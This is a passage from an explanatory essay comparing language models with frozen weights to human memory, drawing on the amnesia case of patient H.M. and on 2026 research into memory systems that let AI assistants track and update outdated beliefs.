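The survey makes it harder to argue that a frozen model lacks something people regularly use. The participants could have looked up the poverty figures at any time in those twenty years, but most evidently hadn't. A model with a year-old cutoff would probably do better on the same questions, since the answers change slowly and its training text contains the statistics. People have the advantage when the question is who heads a company. Employees and customers would soon hear about Baker without looking for news,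 while the model would need a search.

### Patient H.M.

The human condition closest to frozen weights is anterograde amnesia, the inability to form new lasting memories. Its most famous case is Henry Molaison, whom researchers called H.M. In 1953 a surgeon removed parts of both his temporal lobes, including much of the hippocampus, to treat severe epilepsy. Afterward, Molaison could still hold a conversation, name objects and recall facts he had learned long before, but he retained almost nothing new.

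The surgeon William Scoville and the psychologist Brenda Milner reported in 1957 that when Milner examined the patient H.M. in April 1955, he gave the date as March 1953 and his age as 27, although he was 29. The date he gave was a few months before his operation. Similarly, most of the models that Pęzik and colleagues tested gave a training cutoff that was too early.

*Semantic Memory and the Hippocampus* (Duff, Covington and colleagues, 2020) reviews what H.M. could learn after his brain surgery. In one experiment, researchers tried to teach him eight rare words, such as "quotidian". Healthy people learned the words in 7.3 trials on average. H.M. learned none, and the researchers estimated he would have needed 335 trials.

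He picked up a little about public events. *Compensating for Language Deficits in Amnesia II* quotes a 1970 interview in which he knew that Americans had gone to fight in Vietnam but, when asked for the date, replied "the date I cannot give". One explanation is that television mentioned the war constantly but its starting date only rarely. Researchers later tested him on people who had become famous after his operation. He knew something about only a fraction of the people healthy participants knew, and his knowledge was patchy. He might correctly identify a name as famous without knowing whether it belonged to a man or a woman.

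This slow learning from repetition, which left him with a fact but no date, resembles a model's training more than its use after release. A frozen model can't learn even that much from what it reads. H.M. also learned new motor skills and, as *A Case of Post-Traumatic Retrograde and Anterograde Loss of Autobiographical Memory* notes, learned the layout of his house by walking from room to room every day.

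Duff and colleagues describe four other patients with amnesia who did better still. In a repeated game, they described abstract figures to a friend or spouse, inventing labels such as "siesta man". They became faster at the same rate as healthy people and kept the benefit six months later. But they had made up the labels from things they already knew. When their partners chose the labels, patients learned little.

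A frozen model has some advantages over H.M. It can use several novels' worth of new text in one conversation, while he lost new information soon after his attention shifted. Its weights also don't degrade. Duff and colleagues report that patients with amnesia could list only about half as many features of common things, such as a shirt, as healthy people could, which suggests that even their old knowledge had deteriorated.

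H.M. lost most of his ability to form lasting new beliefs but, like Rip Van Winkle, plainly still understood what it means for a statement to be true. His case is a problem for the view that a concept of truth requires that ability. However, he had acquired the concept as a child with a healthy brain, so his case shows only that someone can keep it after losing most of the ability to learn facts, not that anyone could acquire it without that ability. A model likewise acquired whatever concepts it has while its weights were still changing.

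### Where the differences come from

Frozen weights explain fewer of the differences between people and models than one might expect.

| | People | Bare frozen model | Main cause of the difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lasting change | Usually remember a correction, though the old belief may still affect their reasoning | Loses the correction when the conversation ends | Frozen weights |
| Sense of the date | Know roughly how much time has passed | Has only the context and its training text to go on | Frozen weights, and a product that doesn't supply the date |
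| Source of a belief | Sometimes remember it | Keeps no record of which text taught it what | The training method |
| Unprompted checking | Check occasionally, and hear news without looking for it | Does nothing until a prompt arrives | The product |
| Related beliefs | Often fail to change them | Often fails to change them | Neither: the failure also occurs after retraining |

Saved notes can make a correction last without changing the weights. The agent in *EvoBelief* (2026) tests its beliefs about its surroundings by acting, and stores the ones that pass for use in later tasks. It is less clear whether this counts as memory in the human sense. *Learning to Remember* (2026), a survey of such systems, uses terms from human psychology but warns that these terms don't show that the two kinds of memory are equivalent.

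A person who has been out of contact for a year still knows that about a year has passed, because they lived through it. A frozen model has to get the date from the product it runs in. If it then treats that date as fiction, as Gemini 3 Pro did, the fault is in how it was trained to handle dates.

Even continuous training would not preserve the source of a belief. Gradient descent combines the effects of many texts in the same weights, so a model retrained every night would still have no record that "Adams" came from articles written before March 2026. Remembering the source helps people judge whether a belief might be out of date, although Ross's students knew where their scores had come from and still couldn't disregard them.

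A product can keep the records that the weights lack. *PACMI* (2026) describes a memory system that records which memories support which others, so that when new evidence undermines one memory, the software can also find the conclusions that depend on it. The paper's test questions cover the current state of affairs, an outdated assumption and the past. A model that had fully updated about Baker would have to answer similar questions. Jon Doyle's truth maintenance systems of 1979 already kept track of the reasons for each belief.

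Whether a model checks its beliefs unprompted depends almost entirely on product design. Software could search for changes every morning and save the results for later conversations, with the same weights. Most people don't check their beliefs this systematically, but they often learn of changes by accident, as when a colleague mentions Baker at lunch and they drop their belief about Adams. A chatbot that runs only when a user writes to it doesn't come across changes by accident.

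Product design also affects how far a change spreads to related beliefs. Chao and colleagues examined LightMem, a memory system that stores facts from conversations. When new evidence arrived, the system found the outdated memory among its three closest matches in 60.5% of cases, but it classified only 3.3% of those memories as needing an update. The researchers then built CUPMEM, which identifies the old memories a new remark affects as soon as the remark arrives. With GPT-4o mini as the underlying model, this raised the score on their own test from 8.7% to 68.0% without changing the weights.

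Most of the gain came from questions about the old fact and requests that assumed it. On requests that mentioned neither remark, CUPMEM scored 32% for the same fact and 43% for related facts, well below Gemini 3.1 Pro's scores when given the whole conversation. Good records can stop an assistant from agreeing that a user with a broken leg still cycles to work, but the model still has to take the injury into account when the user asks only for a commuting plan.
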